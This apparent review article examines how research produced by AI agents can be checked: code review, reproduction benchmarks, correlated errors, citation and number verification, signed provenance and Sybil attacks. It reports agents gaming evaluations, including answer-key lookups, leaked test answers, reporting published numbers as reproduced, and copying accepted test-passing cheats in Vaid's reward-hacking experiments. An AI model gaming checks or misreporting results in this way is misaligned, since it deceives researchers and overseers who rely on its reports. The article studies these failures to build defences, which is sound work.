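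When a credit outage stopped the journal's referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found that the code in each did not match the paper's claims. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

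The text-only reviews were more useful as a source of things to test. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. 77 of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). An editor who acted on every major criticism untested would have been wrong about half the time, and one who ignored the minor ones would have missed 24 serious problems.

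The agents were weakest at interpretation. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated it as proof of no effect. If Petrel compared two fertilisers on five fields and found no significant difference, the fertilisers might be equally good, or five fields might be too few to reveal a difference. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Rerunning the code wouldn't necessarily expose either mistake, since the numbers can be accurate.

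Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. The finding on novelty is well supported. In the agents' largest research area, 20% of their studies introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 90% of human papers accepted at major conferences. The finding on rigour is less secure. According to Maier, it comes from two AI models that rated 202 agent studies and matched human preprints from the text alone. In the same trial, all 21 text-only AI judges tested failed a basic check against text with its words scrambled. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from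 the human ones.

### What reviewers miss without the code

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared text-only review with review of the code on a separate set of papers. In their ResearchArena test, the agents Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. An AI reviewer from Stanford scored the manuscripts from 0 to 10. All three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and two members of the team inspected each paper by hand.

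Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 from a reviewer that saw only the text, slightly above the 5.42 that the same reviewer gave typical human submissions to ICLR 2025. When reviewers could also see the code, the average fell by 0.85 for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42 for Codex. Access to the code may not explain the whole drop, because the reviewers with access also followed different instructions.

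The inspection by hand is more convincing. The team found results or settings that didn't match the code or its output in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Bad references, including real works cited with wrong details, appeared in 8%, 36% and 72% of their papers, respectively. Yet the text-only reviewer had scored Codex's papers half a point below Claude Code's. The lower score may be partly justified, because Codex ran too few experiments in 41% of its papers, compared with 26% for Claude Code. But a reader who relied on the scores would have preferred Claude Code, even though its papers misreported results or settings about six times as often.

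The team judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference. Newer models have since replaced the ones all three agents ran on, so the rates may well be lower now. The differences between the agents are a reason to measure each one separately rather than quote one error rate for all.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) offers some evidence in favour of text-only AI review. It reports that an AI reviewer matched conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers a reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers it would reject. Zhang and colleagues found 76% and 48% on those two measures for the Stanford reviewer, an average of 62%, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Human reviewers usually work from the text too, so an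 AI can match them without being able to detect a made-up result.

AI reviewers may also be poor judges of which research is worthwhile. In a study described in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had developed from their own papers, and automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. Text written for AI reviewers can also mislead them, as *BadScientist* demonstrates.

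Human-written papers can also have gaps between text and code. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), agents ran experiments on other researchers' published code and found a paper that stated a setting its code didn't use, which a reviewer with only the manuscript couldn't have noticed.

### Rerunning the same code

Petrel could check a published result by rerunning the original code, by writing its own analysis of the same data, or by collecting new data. Each method is harder for agents than the one before, and a success with it is worth more.

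The best results for rerunning code come from Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. They gave two agents the data and code behind 54 papers and set them 221 tasks. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right, and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex's figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Much of the difference arose because Claude Code fixed practical problems that Codex often didn't, such as missing software and file paths that worked only on the author's computer.

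Agents had done much worse a year earlier on *REPRO-Bench* (2025), where they graded how reproducible social science papers were. The best accuracy on that test was 36.6%, according to Alizadeh and colleagues. The tasks were different, so better agents don't explain all of the rise. Alizadeh and colleagues also kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Their figures therefore measure the agents' skill on code that works.

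The ten impossible tasks matter most for a platform that accepts replication reports. Both agents recognised all ten as impossible when they had only the code and data. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to report the paper's numbers as if they had reproduced them.

The team then told the agents to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published results. On the impossible tasks, Codex's accuracy fell further, to 60.0%, but Claude Code's was 70.0%, slightly higher than with the paper alone. For Claude Code, then, seeing the published results seems to have lowered accuracy, and the instruction to confirm them didn't lower it further. These percentages are rough because they come from ten tasks with three runs each. Still, a platform should be wary of a success report from an agent that,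 like Petrel, had seen the published number.

People also fail to reproduce many results, often because of what the authors provide. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that human teams fully reproduced 58.2% of articles from the authors' final datasets but only 28.4% from the raw data. Much of the difficulty was working out how the authors had cleaned the data and whom they had excluded. An agent that reports that it couldn't reproduce a result may have run into the same problem.

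Combining people and AI doesn't automatically help. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared people working alone, people with AI assistance and teams that left most of the work to the AI. AI working autonomously reproduced 37% of results. AI assistance gave people no measurable advantage, and the assisted teams found fewer major errors than people working alone. The trial used general-purpose language models, and Brodeur and colleagues regard 37% as a lower bound on what AI can do.

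The case for agents is much stronger when nobody would otherwise check the work. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI workflow on 4,452 sets of data and code from five leading economics journals. Most earlier projects had covered dozens or hundreds of articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy need not affect a paper's conclusion, so somebody still has to work out which of the 3,460 matter, as curl's maintainers had to do with vulnerability reports.

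### Reanalysing the same data

Rerunning code repeats any mistakes in it, but an agent that writes its own analysis from the paper's description may avoid them. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 social science papers that people had already verified as reproducible. The agents got the data and a description of the methods, but not the original code or results. In early versions of the test, agents that could see the results often copied them.

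The main measure was how often an agent's estimate had the same sign as the original, for example when both showed that a policy raised turnout. Agreement ranged from 75% to 91% across the agents, but guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. More than 80% of the best agent's estimates fell within the original's 95% margin of error. These figures exclude estimates that an agent failed to produce, and the best agent failed to produce 14% of its estimates.

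Many of the failures probably weren't the agents' fault. One paper didn't explain how its data recorded party membership. One agent treated 100 as the code for Democrat, while another correctly used 200 and got closer to the published result. An AI model that traced the discrepancies identified vague or inaccurate papers as the most common cause. That ranking is uncertain, because people who checked 49 of the model's explanations confirmed only 33.

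The same agent also gave different estimates from one run to the next. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the test on 20 papers, between 25% and 32% of the estimates they compared across runs differed by more than the original's margin of error. If Petrel reanalyses a dataset once and gets a different answer from the paper's, the laboratory should at least run the analysis again before reporting that the paper failed to replicate.

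In machine learning, agents often have to rebuild an experiment from scratch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best agent tested in early 2025 scored 27% on a set of such tasks, compared with 41% for human experts. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a newer test of 310 tasks from 100 papers, in which agents must recreate a figure without seeing the original. The company trained a model for these tasks and reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but no agent came close to completing them all. The result is promising, but Inherent designed both the test and the winning model.

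### Collecting new data

New data provide the hardest test of a finding, and many published findings fail it. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) summarises a large replication project across economics, education, sociology and other fields. An agent that always reported a successful replication would therefore be right about half the time.

Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026), in *ReplicatorBench*, tested agents on 39 claims that human teams had already retested on new data, 20 of which had held up. The best agent, running on GPT-5, reached the same verdict as the human team on 76.9% of the claims, and the worst on 48.7%. The researchers gave the agents the new data and analysis code for this part of the test, and GPT-5 did worse without the code.

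The agents struggled to find suitable data on their own. For 19 studies whose replication data were available online, the GPT-5 agent found at least one of the right sources 63% of the time and all of them 16% of the time. Newer models may search better. But many of the claims came from experiments, and somebody has to recruit participants to retest those. Petrel can't collect new data either, such as soil samples.

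Agents may be most useful in fields such as finance, where new data accumulate without anyone running an experiment. Schwartz and colleagues mention a project by Muravyev that used an AI pipeline to re-estimate 1,005 published finance results on market data from after the original studies ended.

### Ten confirmations from one model

Whether asking several agents makes up for their unreliability depends on how independent their mistakes are, as with reviews.

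Suppose agents check 1,000 findings, half of them true. Each agent confirms 90% of the true findings and 20% of the false ones. If one agent checks each finding, 450 true findings and 100 false ones pass, so a confirmed finding has an 82% chance of being true. If ten independent agents must all confirm a finding, about 174 true findings pass (500 × 0.9¹⁰) and practically no false ones do (500 × 0.2¹⁰ = 0.00005).

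Now suppose that all ten agents run on one model, with the same error rates as before, but that half of each agent's errors come from blind spots that every copy shares. Ten per cent of the false findings, or 50, will then fool all ten agents. The shared blind spots also make every agent miss 25 true findings. Each agent confirms any one of the other 475 with probability 0.9/0.95, so all ten confirm 475 × (0.9/0.95)¹⁰, or about 277.

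| Who confirmed the finding | True findings | False findings | Chance it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| Two independent agents | 405 | 20 | 95% |
| Ten independent agents | 174 | Almost none | Nearly 100% |
| Ten agents on one model | 277 | 50 | 85% |

Nine more confirmations from the same model raise the chance that a finding is true by only three percentage points, and confirmations from two independent agents are stronger evidence than all ten. A majority vote would reject fewer true findings, but even with a thousand copies of the model, about one in ten of the findings it endorsed would be false.

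The assumption about blind spots is the important one, and it seems realistic. It implies a correlation of 0.44 to 0.47 between two agents' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 between nine models from seven companies that judged whether one sentence followed from another. For *k* judges with an average correlation *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

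*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Nine judges with a correlation of *φ* = 0.391 provide the equivalent of 9/4.13, or 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges never raises this above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli's human annotators weren't fully independent either, but they provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

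Models shared mistakes in other tests too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when one model answered an estimation question repeatedly, its answers varied independently around a shared error, so averaging them removes the variation but leaves the error.

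Mixing models, as MoltJournal does for its review panels, should reduce shared mistakes somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that related models shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate ones. *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference in shared mistakes between models from the same family and models from different families. If models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, mixing them may help less over time. None of these tests involved replication reports, so the correlation between agents' errors on them is unknown. A platform could estimate it by giving agents studies with known flaws and counting how often they miss the same flaws.

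### Copying an accepted shortcut

Agents can also influence one another when they can see earlier reports. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 coding agents to find out how cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The agents were told to report a faulty test and forbidden to write code that recognised it and returned the expected answer.

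Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' code, where anything that passed the tests was marked as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. When the record showed that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, 68% of agents copied the cheat, compared with 96% when it did not.

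Honest agents could limit the damage if they spoke up early. A warning in the team's chat kept cheating to 20% when the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, but after acceptance, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Behavior also varied a lot between models. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

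On a research platform, the equivalent cheat might be a replication report that repeats the published number without a proper run. If the platform accepts it, later agents may learn that this is good enough, and ten reports could share one bad method even if the agents ran on ten different models. This extrapolates from programming problems, where the cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that correct code couldn't. But a platform could easily reduce the risk by hiding existing replication reports from an agent until it has filed its own.

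That wouldn't stop agents that cheat without encouragement. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the three models that cheated most showed no sign of peer influence. For one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, 86% of agents had written the expected answer into their code before their colleague posted anything.

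## What can be checked before an agent's filing counts?

Some agents cheat without encouragement and careful ones still make mistakes, so a platform has to check filings before it counts them. It can ask six questions about a paper, each harder to answer than the last. Does every cited work exist? Are its details right? Does it support the sentence that cites it? Does each reported number match the output files? Does the code produce that output? Does the conclusion follow? The costs below are rough estimates.

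| Check | What a pass establishes | Can software do it now? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited work exists | There is something for a reader to look up | Mostly | Seconds of searching; up to an hour of a person's time per flag |
| Its details match | The reference leads to the right work | Mostly | Little extra, since the same search returns them |
| It supports the sentence | The citation is evidence for the claim | Partly | A model call or several minutes of reading per citation |
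| The number matches the output file | The paper reports what the experiment recorded | Partly | Often under a second per paper, if the author supplies the calculation |
| The code produces that output | Anyone who runs the files gets the same result | Often, if the files are complete | Minutes to days of computing |
| The conclusion follows | The evidence justifies the claim | No | Hours of an expert's time |

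A platform can run the easy checks on every filing and save the laborious ones for a random sample, or for papers others are about to build on, but the easiest check tests for one of the rarest errors.

### Invented references

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran the first check on 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Their program searched for the title of each of 2.2 million references and flagged the 2,530 whose closest match was less than about 90% similar. Sixteen people then spent about a month looking those up by hand.

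Of these, 1,301 were real works that the program had failed to match and 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. The team couldn't trace 603 of them, and the other 136 were real works with wrong details. Invalid references appeared in 1.07% of the papers. The yearly share stayed below 1% until 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

Some of the untraceable works may be internal reports that the public can't see, and some errors are innocent. For example, sixteen papers cited the same real article under the same wrong title, probably because a conference website's "cite" button supplied the wrong title.

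The team also rechecked 400 references that the program had accepted and found no errors. A sample of that size does not rule out an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean some 16,000 missed errors across 2.2 million references. The program also compared only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would have passed.

Fabricated references are becoming more common in medicine too. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

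In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of references they couldn't match in papers from before language models came into wide use, and subtracted it from the share in later papers. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences and law. They estimate that four archives took in about 147,000 invented references that year. Subtracting the earlier rate removes most ordinary matching errors, but it can't show which individual references are invented.

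Existing safeguards catch few suspect references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% get past arXiv's moderators, who don't routinely audit reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of the suspect references were still there. A platform that checks references itself would therefore not be duplicating existing checks.

### False alarms

In January 2026, an audit of 50 surveys about language models reported that 17% of their references could not be traced. Its author withdrew the figure in November. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reports a new audit of the 50 papers, which found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check (0.14%), all in four of the papers.

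The software used in the first audit read the references from PDFs. When an identifier ran into the next word, the software looked up the combined string, found nothing and recorded the reference as a phantom. It also appears to have mistaken pieces of tables for references. It recovered no references from 16 papers, including three of the four with fabrications. None of the 939 references it labelled phantoms was among the 13 fabrications.

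İlter's second audit used the authors' source files instead, which removes most of these errors. Even so, only five of the 49 candidates from its first pass were fabricated. Eight more fabrications looked like slightly garbled references to real works. Nine of the 13 combined parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist, which İlter calls chimeric. One gave the correct arXiv number for a real paper, Self-Refine, but invented the authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Software that only tests whether the identifier works would accept it.

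Comparing the authors and title with the official record should expose that reference. But İlter's automated author comparison flagged only two of the nine chimeric references, and somebody had to read the rest. İlter made the final judgements with an AI assistant and no second human checker. Eleven of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so another sample of 50 surveys could easily give a different rate.

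Ready-made citation checkers also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 of the bad ones.

False alarms matter most when fabrication is rare. Suppose a platform receives 200 papers a week with 50 references each, and 0.14% of the references are fabricated. That makes 14 fabrications among 10,000 references. Now suppose its checker is much better than RefChecker, catching 95% of fabrications and flagging only 1% of good references. It will flag about 13 fabrications and 100 good references, so only 12% of its flags are right. In general, if *r* is the share of references that are fabricated, *s* the share of those that the checker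 catches and *f* the share of good references it flags, the share of flags that are right is

*sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

With *f* at 0.1%, the share rises to 57%. With RefChecker's 51%, the platform would get about 5,000 false alarms a week. For example, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, confirmed only 30 of its 464 initial candidates.

Checking flags by hand takes a lot of staff time. If Xu's sixteen checkers worked full time, each flag took about an hour, so 113 flags a week would occupy nearly three full-time people. Sending each flag back to the agent that filed the paper would take less. An agent that cited a real but obscure thesis can reply with a link or a copy, which is much harder for an agent that invented the reference. The platform could mark the reference as unconfirmed until the agent replies.

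Reference checks should separate "not found" from "not checked", as İlter advises, because an offline database provides no evidence either way. A fabricated reference can now get a researcher banned from arXiv, so confusing the two could get an honest author banned.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Far more citations fail the third check. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a review of 15 studies that put the rate of quotation errors at 14.5%. In most of these errors, the source failed to support the statement, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites a higher estimate, 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%. Citations that misstate a real source seem to be roughly a hundred times as common as citations of invented sources, though these studies cover different literatures from İlter's.

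AI models also cite real works that don't fully support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models gave in answers to biomedical questions. All of them led to real works, so a platform that checked only for existence would have passed every one. Only 37% of the cited works fully supported the claim, and another 47% supported part of it. Between 11% and 16% were the wrong paper, depending on which AI model did the judging.

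*Understanding before verifying* (2026) explains that citations are hard for software to check partly because a sentence often contains claims its source was never meant to support. Suppose Petrel writes that cheap sensors drift in wet soil, cites a paper for this, and adds in the same sentence that it therefore recalibrated its own sensor weekly. A program that searches the cited paper for everything in the sentence won't find the weekly recalibration and may reject a valid citation. It first has to identify which part of the sentence the citation is meant to support.

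Authors could make citations easier to check by pointing to the passage they rely on. With reproducible-science's open-source tool *citations*, the author stores the passage and a fingerprint of the source file, and the software confirms that the passage appears in the file. The documentation states that this doesn't show that the passage supports the sentence citing it, but a reviewer can then read one paragraph instead of thirty pages. *Symposium*'s declared evidence, with an address for each piece, should save reviewers time in the same way.

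### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents' numbers go wrong in much the same way as their citations. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers that nine AI agents had written about open problems in the physical and computational sciences. People traced a sample of 211 reported results back to the agents' own files and found that 53 were unsupported. Six of those were missing from the files, and the other 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, run or measure. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the team estimates that about four in five unsupported numbers are misplaced in this way.

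One agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported that a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds a step had taken. A program that just searches the files for each number would find both numbers and accept them. In the team's tests, this kind of search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

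Their own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the file. If *C* is the set of words in the paper and *E* the set in the file, the match gets a score of

|*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|),

where the bars count the words in each set. Shared words raise the score, and long, generic labels lower it. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly altered numbers. It certifies the original only if it scores at least 0.12 and beats all ten.

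In one paper, the checker certified an entropy of 0.8749, which matched a value labelled as an entropy in the output. The match scored 0.38. In another paper, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 values, but the checker did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11.

The checker certified 85 numbers, and people agreed with 78 of those decisions (92%). But it certifies only about a quarter of all results, and people could trace most of the numbers it didn't certify (57% in one sample and 72% in the other). A platform that treated "not certified" as "false" would reject more good numbers than bad ones.

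A language model given the same evidence as the checker recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. It would make sense to let the checker certify what it can and use a language model to sort the rest for people to review.

### Recomputing each number

The checker has to guess which calculation a sentence refers to, but the agent that wrote the sentence should be able to identify it. *PAPERANCHOR* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a method that requires an agent to attach a recipe to every number it adds or changes. The recipe is a few lines of code that calculate the value from the raw data. Suppose Petrel writes that its sensor's average error is 8.2%. Its recipe would open the file of readings, calculate the error and return, say, 8.2314.

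The software reruns the recipe whenever the agent edits the paper. A number passes if it satisfies three rules:

1. The recipe's value rounds to the printed number.
2. The recipe reads at least one raw data file, and every file it reads was there before the writing began and hasn't changed since.
3. The recipe neither contains the printed number nor rounds the result itself.

The second rule stops an agent from creating a data file to match its claim. A determined cheat could probably still get around the third rule, for instance by writing 2 × 4.1 instead of 8.2.

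Nguyen and Bagci tested PaperAnchor on 300 numbers that agents had written while revising papers. People recalculated 122 of them and found 16 errors, of which PaperAnchor caught 14. It also flagged 27 correct numbers. False alarms do less harm here than with references, because the agent gets the message while it is still writing and can correct the recipe straight away. For the two errors PaperAnchor missed, the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one, the paper reported 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so the right count was 12.

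Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had an agent revise them. About 3.1 errors per paper survived with no check, and 3.0 survived when the agent could choose whether to run PaperAnchor. None survived when PaperAnchor ran automatically after each edit, even when the agent was instructed to protect the paper's headline results. The recipes were all correct to begin with, so the test couldn't include the kind of error that PaperAnchor misses. The result is still a good reason for a platform to run the check itself rather than just recommend it.

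Asking AI reviewers to look for wrong numbers is no substitute for checking the numbers directly. When five numbers in a paper were wrong, more than 90% of AI reviews quoted at least one of them, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

PaperAnchor takes the raw data as given. The fifth check starts a step earlier, by rerunning the experiment's code. Agents do this well when the files are complete, but the files are often incomplete. *Agentic Publication Protocol* (Lu and Qi, 2026) cites a study of papers in the journal Science in which researchers could get the data and code for only 44% and reproduce the main findings of only 26%. The agents that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied typically took between 1.3 and 19.5 hours to produce a paper, depending on the model, which gives a rough upper limit on the time needed to rerun that kind of work.

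Even then, a classifier that trained on its own test answers will get the same high score every time. Reviewers, preferably ones who can see and run the code, still have to judge whether the conclusion follows. AI judges can't yet do this by themselves. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge assess 30 of the papers on the narrower question of research integrity, it passed twice as many as the first.

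### What signatures and public logs prove

These checks are worth little if somebody can change the paper afterwards. Signed provenance deals with this. Suppose the head of Petrel's laboratory has approved the sensor paper and wants readers to be able to confirm that they have the same version.

First, software computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the manuscript, data, code and output files, as in Keita and Homan's attestations. It lists the hashes in a short statement with the date and the approver's name, and the head of the laboratory signs the statement.

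The laboratory then sends the signed statement to a public log and gets a dated receipt. The log accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. A reader who downloads the paper can recalculate the fingerprints, compare them with the statement, check the signature and look up the entry in the log.

The log is needed as well as the signature because the laboratory could otherwise sign a new version in June and date it March, or show one signed version to a journal and another to a funder. Outsiders can keep copies of the log and compare them, so even its operator can't rewrite an entry unnoticed. The files can stay private because the log needs only their hashes. A standard for such logs already exists, and hashing and signing take very little computation.

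Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, build on these tools in a protocol for what they call Publication Authority. It determines only whether an exact version may be published now. Suppose the head of the laboratory approves a sentence that says the sensor works in sandy soil, and Petrel then deletes "in sandy soil". The data, code and signature on the approval are still genuine, but the approval is for a different claim, so the protocol requires Petrel to get a new approval before publishing.

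The protocol checks six things separately: the evidence, the computer runs, what the authors measured, the human approval, the version readers see and the plan for later corrections. Each gets a pass, a fail or "cannot verify". The paper gets a single-use permit only if all six pass.

The dates have to be in the right order too. If the evidence closes on 1 March, the head of the laboratory can approve the paper on 3 March, the platform can verify everything on 4 March, and the permit can run from 5 to 12 March. An earlier draft of the protocol used one date for both the close of evidence and the verification. Tiltack and colleagues found that this allowed a proof of approval to be dated before the approval, so they separated the two dates.

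Such a record shows which version somebody authorised, under whose key and when, but not that the sensor works. Tiltack and colleagues state that the protocol offers no protection against an approver who signs a false claim, or against people who collude. The protocol also can't prove that the head of the laboratory was at the keyboard, because somebody else may have had the key. So far they have tested the rules in computer models and on constructed cases, but not at a working publisher.

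### Fieldwork, laboratories and theory

One objection is that these checks favour research done on a computer. A platform can rerun an entire simulation, but it can't dig up the soil again to confirm Petrel's readings. If readers take every missing tick as a warning, a mediocre simulation will look more trustworthy than a careful field study. That would give agents that seek credit a reason to prefer simulations.

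The reproducibility term in Traxia's confidence score stays at 0.5 until somebody attempts a replication. A field study with perfect marks for everything else therefore scores 0.825 until somebody repeats the fieldwork, while a simulation with the same marks can reach 1 as soon as another agent reruns it.

One reply is to record why a check is missing. Tiltack and colleagues let authors declare that they didn't measure something or that a claim needs no computer run, and an honest declaration can pass. In Lu and Qi's protocol, a theory paper can leave out code and data, and a reproduction report can mark a result as reproduced, blocked, inconsistent or "manual-only". Neither protocol combines the results into one score. Traxia could likewise leave reproducibility out of its average when it doesn't apply, although somebody would have to stop authors from claiming this exemption too often.

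Another reply is that much of this work can be checked. Historians and chemists cite sources, so the first three checks apply to them too. Most laboratory and field studies also use software to turn raw readings into reported numbers, and PaperAnchor's method could cover that step. Some theoretical results are easier to check than a simulation, such as the arrangement of 604 spheres on EinsteinArena.

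These replies deal with unfair scoring better than with the lack of evidence. A "manual-only" label is honest, but it gives the reader no more reason to believe the result. Better equipment would help a little. A soil sensor could sign each reading as it is taken, making the numbers harder to alter later, but the signature wouldn't show whether the sensor was in the right field.

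## How can a record know who stands behind an agent?

Before a platform adds up agents' citations, reviews or replication reports, it needs to know how many people are behind them. Checks on content can't show this. It is hard to find out online, and some of the obvious methods provably fail.

### Why one party can pose as many

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain votes, credit or capacity. In *The Sybil Attack* (Microsoft Research, 2002), Douceur argued that strangers on a large network can practically always do this unless a trusted authority certifies identities.

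A computer receives messages signed with keys but can't identify who sent them, so two keys could belong to two laboratories or to one. Without an authority to vouch for identities, the only direct way for two parties to prove that they are distinct is to do something that one party couldn't do alone. A platform could therefore require every applicant to use a scarce resource, such as computing power, storage or network capacity.

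Douceur suggests testing computing power with a puzzle. The platform sends each applicant a random number *y*, and the applicant must find values *x* and *z* such that the hash of *x*, *y* and *z* joined together ends in *n* binary zeros. Applicants can only guess, and each extra zero doubles the expected number of guesses. The platform can check an answer with a single calculation.

But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the honest applicant with the least computing power. An attacker with *ρ* times that power can present *ρ* identities. If a small laboratory's laptop needs a minute to solve a puzzle, a company with 5,000 times the power can register 5,000 agents in the same minute. The platform also has to test all applicants at once, because otherwise even the laptop could register agents one after another without limit.

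Having existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a platform admits anyone with three vouchers, a party that controls three accounts can use them to admit as many more as it likes. An attacker with the resources for only one identity can also exploit members who test newcomers at different times. On a platform with 300 honest members, the attacker can satisfy three of them under one name, three more under a second name, and so on until it has 100 accepted names. If the platform works with up to a third of its identities dishonest, this attack means it can tolerate only about one dishonest party in 300.

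The consequences for a research platform are easy to calculate:

- **Voting.** Thirty laboratories register one agent each, and another laboratory registers 31. That laboratory has 31 of the 61 votes and wins every ballot.
- **Reputation.** Five independent reviewers give an agent an average of 40 out of 100. Its operator adds 45 ratings of 100 from other accounts, and the average rises to 94.
- **Rate limits.** clawXiv lets each agent post 48 papers a day. An operator with 20 agents can post 960.

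People can get around a submission limit without using fake identities. arXiv's October 2026 cap, which Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, applies to whoever submits a paper. An astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says that Douceur's result leaves certification as the only complete solution. It adds that the certifying authority must ensure each party gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for doing this. Some platforms rely on an authority implicitly. clawXiv, for example, allows one new account per internet address per day, so it relies on the organisations that hand out addresses. Someone could still open 20 accounts in 20 days from one address, or in a single day from 20 addresses.

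A platform doesn't need to block every fake identity if fake identities cost more than they earn. But at the price Ibrahim and colleagues paid for citations, an account that posts one paper with 50 citations to a client's work could earn its owner $300, so a $20 registration fee would deter hardly anyone.

### What each identity check proves

Platforms can choose from several kinds of identity check, and most of them prove less than their names suggest.

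| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | Can one party get many? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access key | The sender has the key | Who the sender is | Yes, in seconds |
| Institutional email | Somebody can read mail at that address | Whether that person is the named researcher | One for each mailbox it controls |
| ORCID iD | Somebody opened an account under that name | Whether the name is real | Yes, though the rules forbid it |
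| Endorsement | An established author was willing to approve the applicant | Whether the work is any good | Yes, with a willing endorser |
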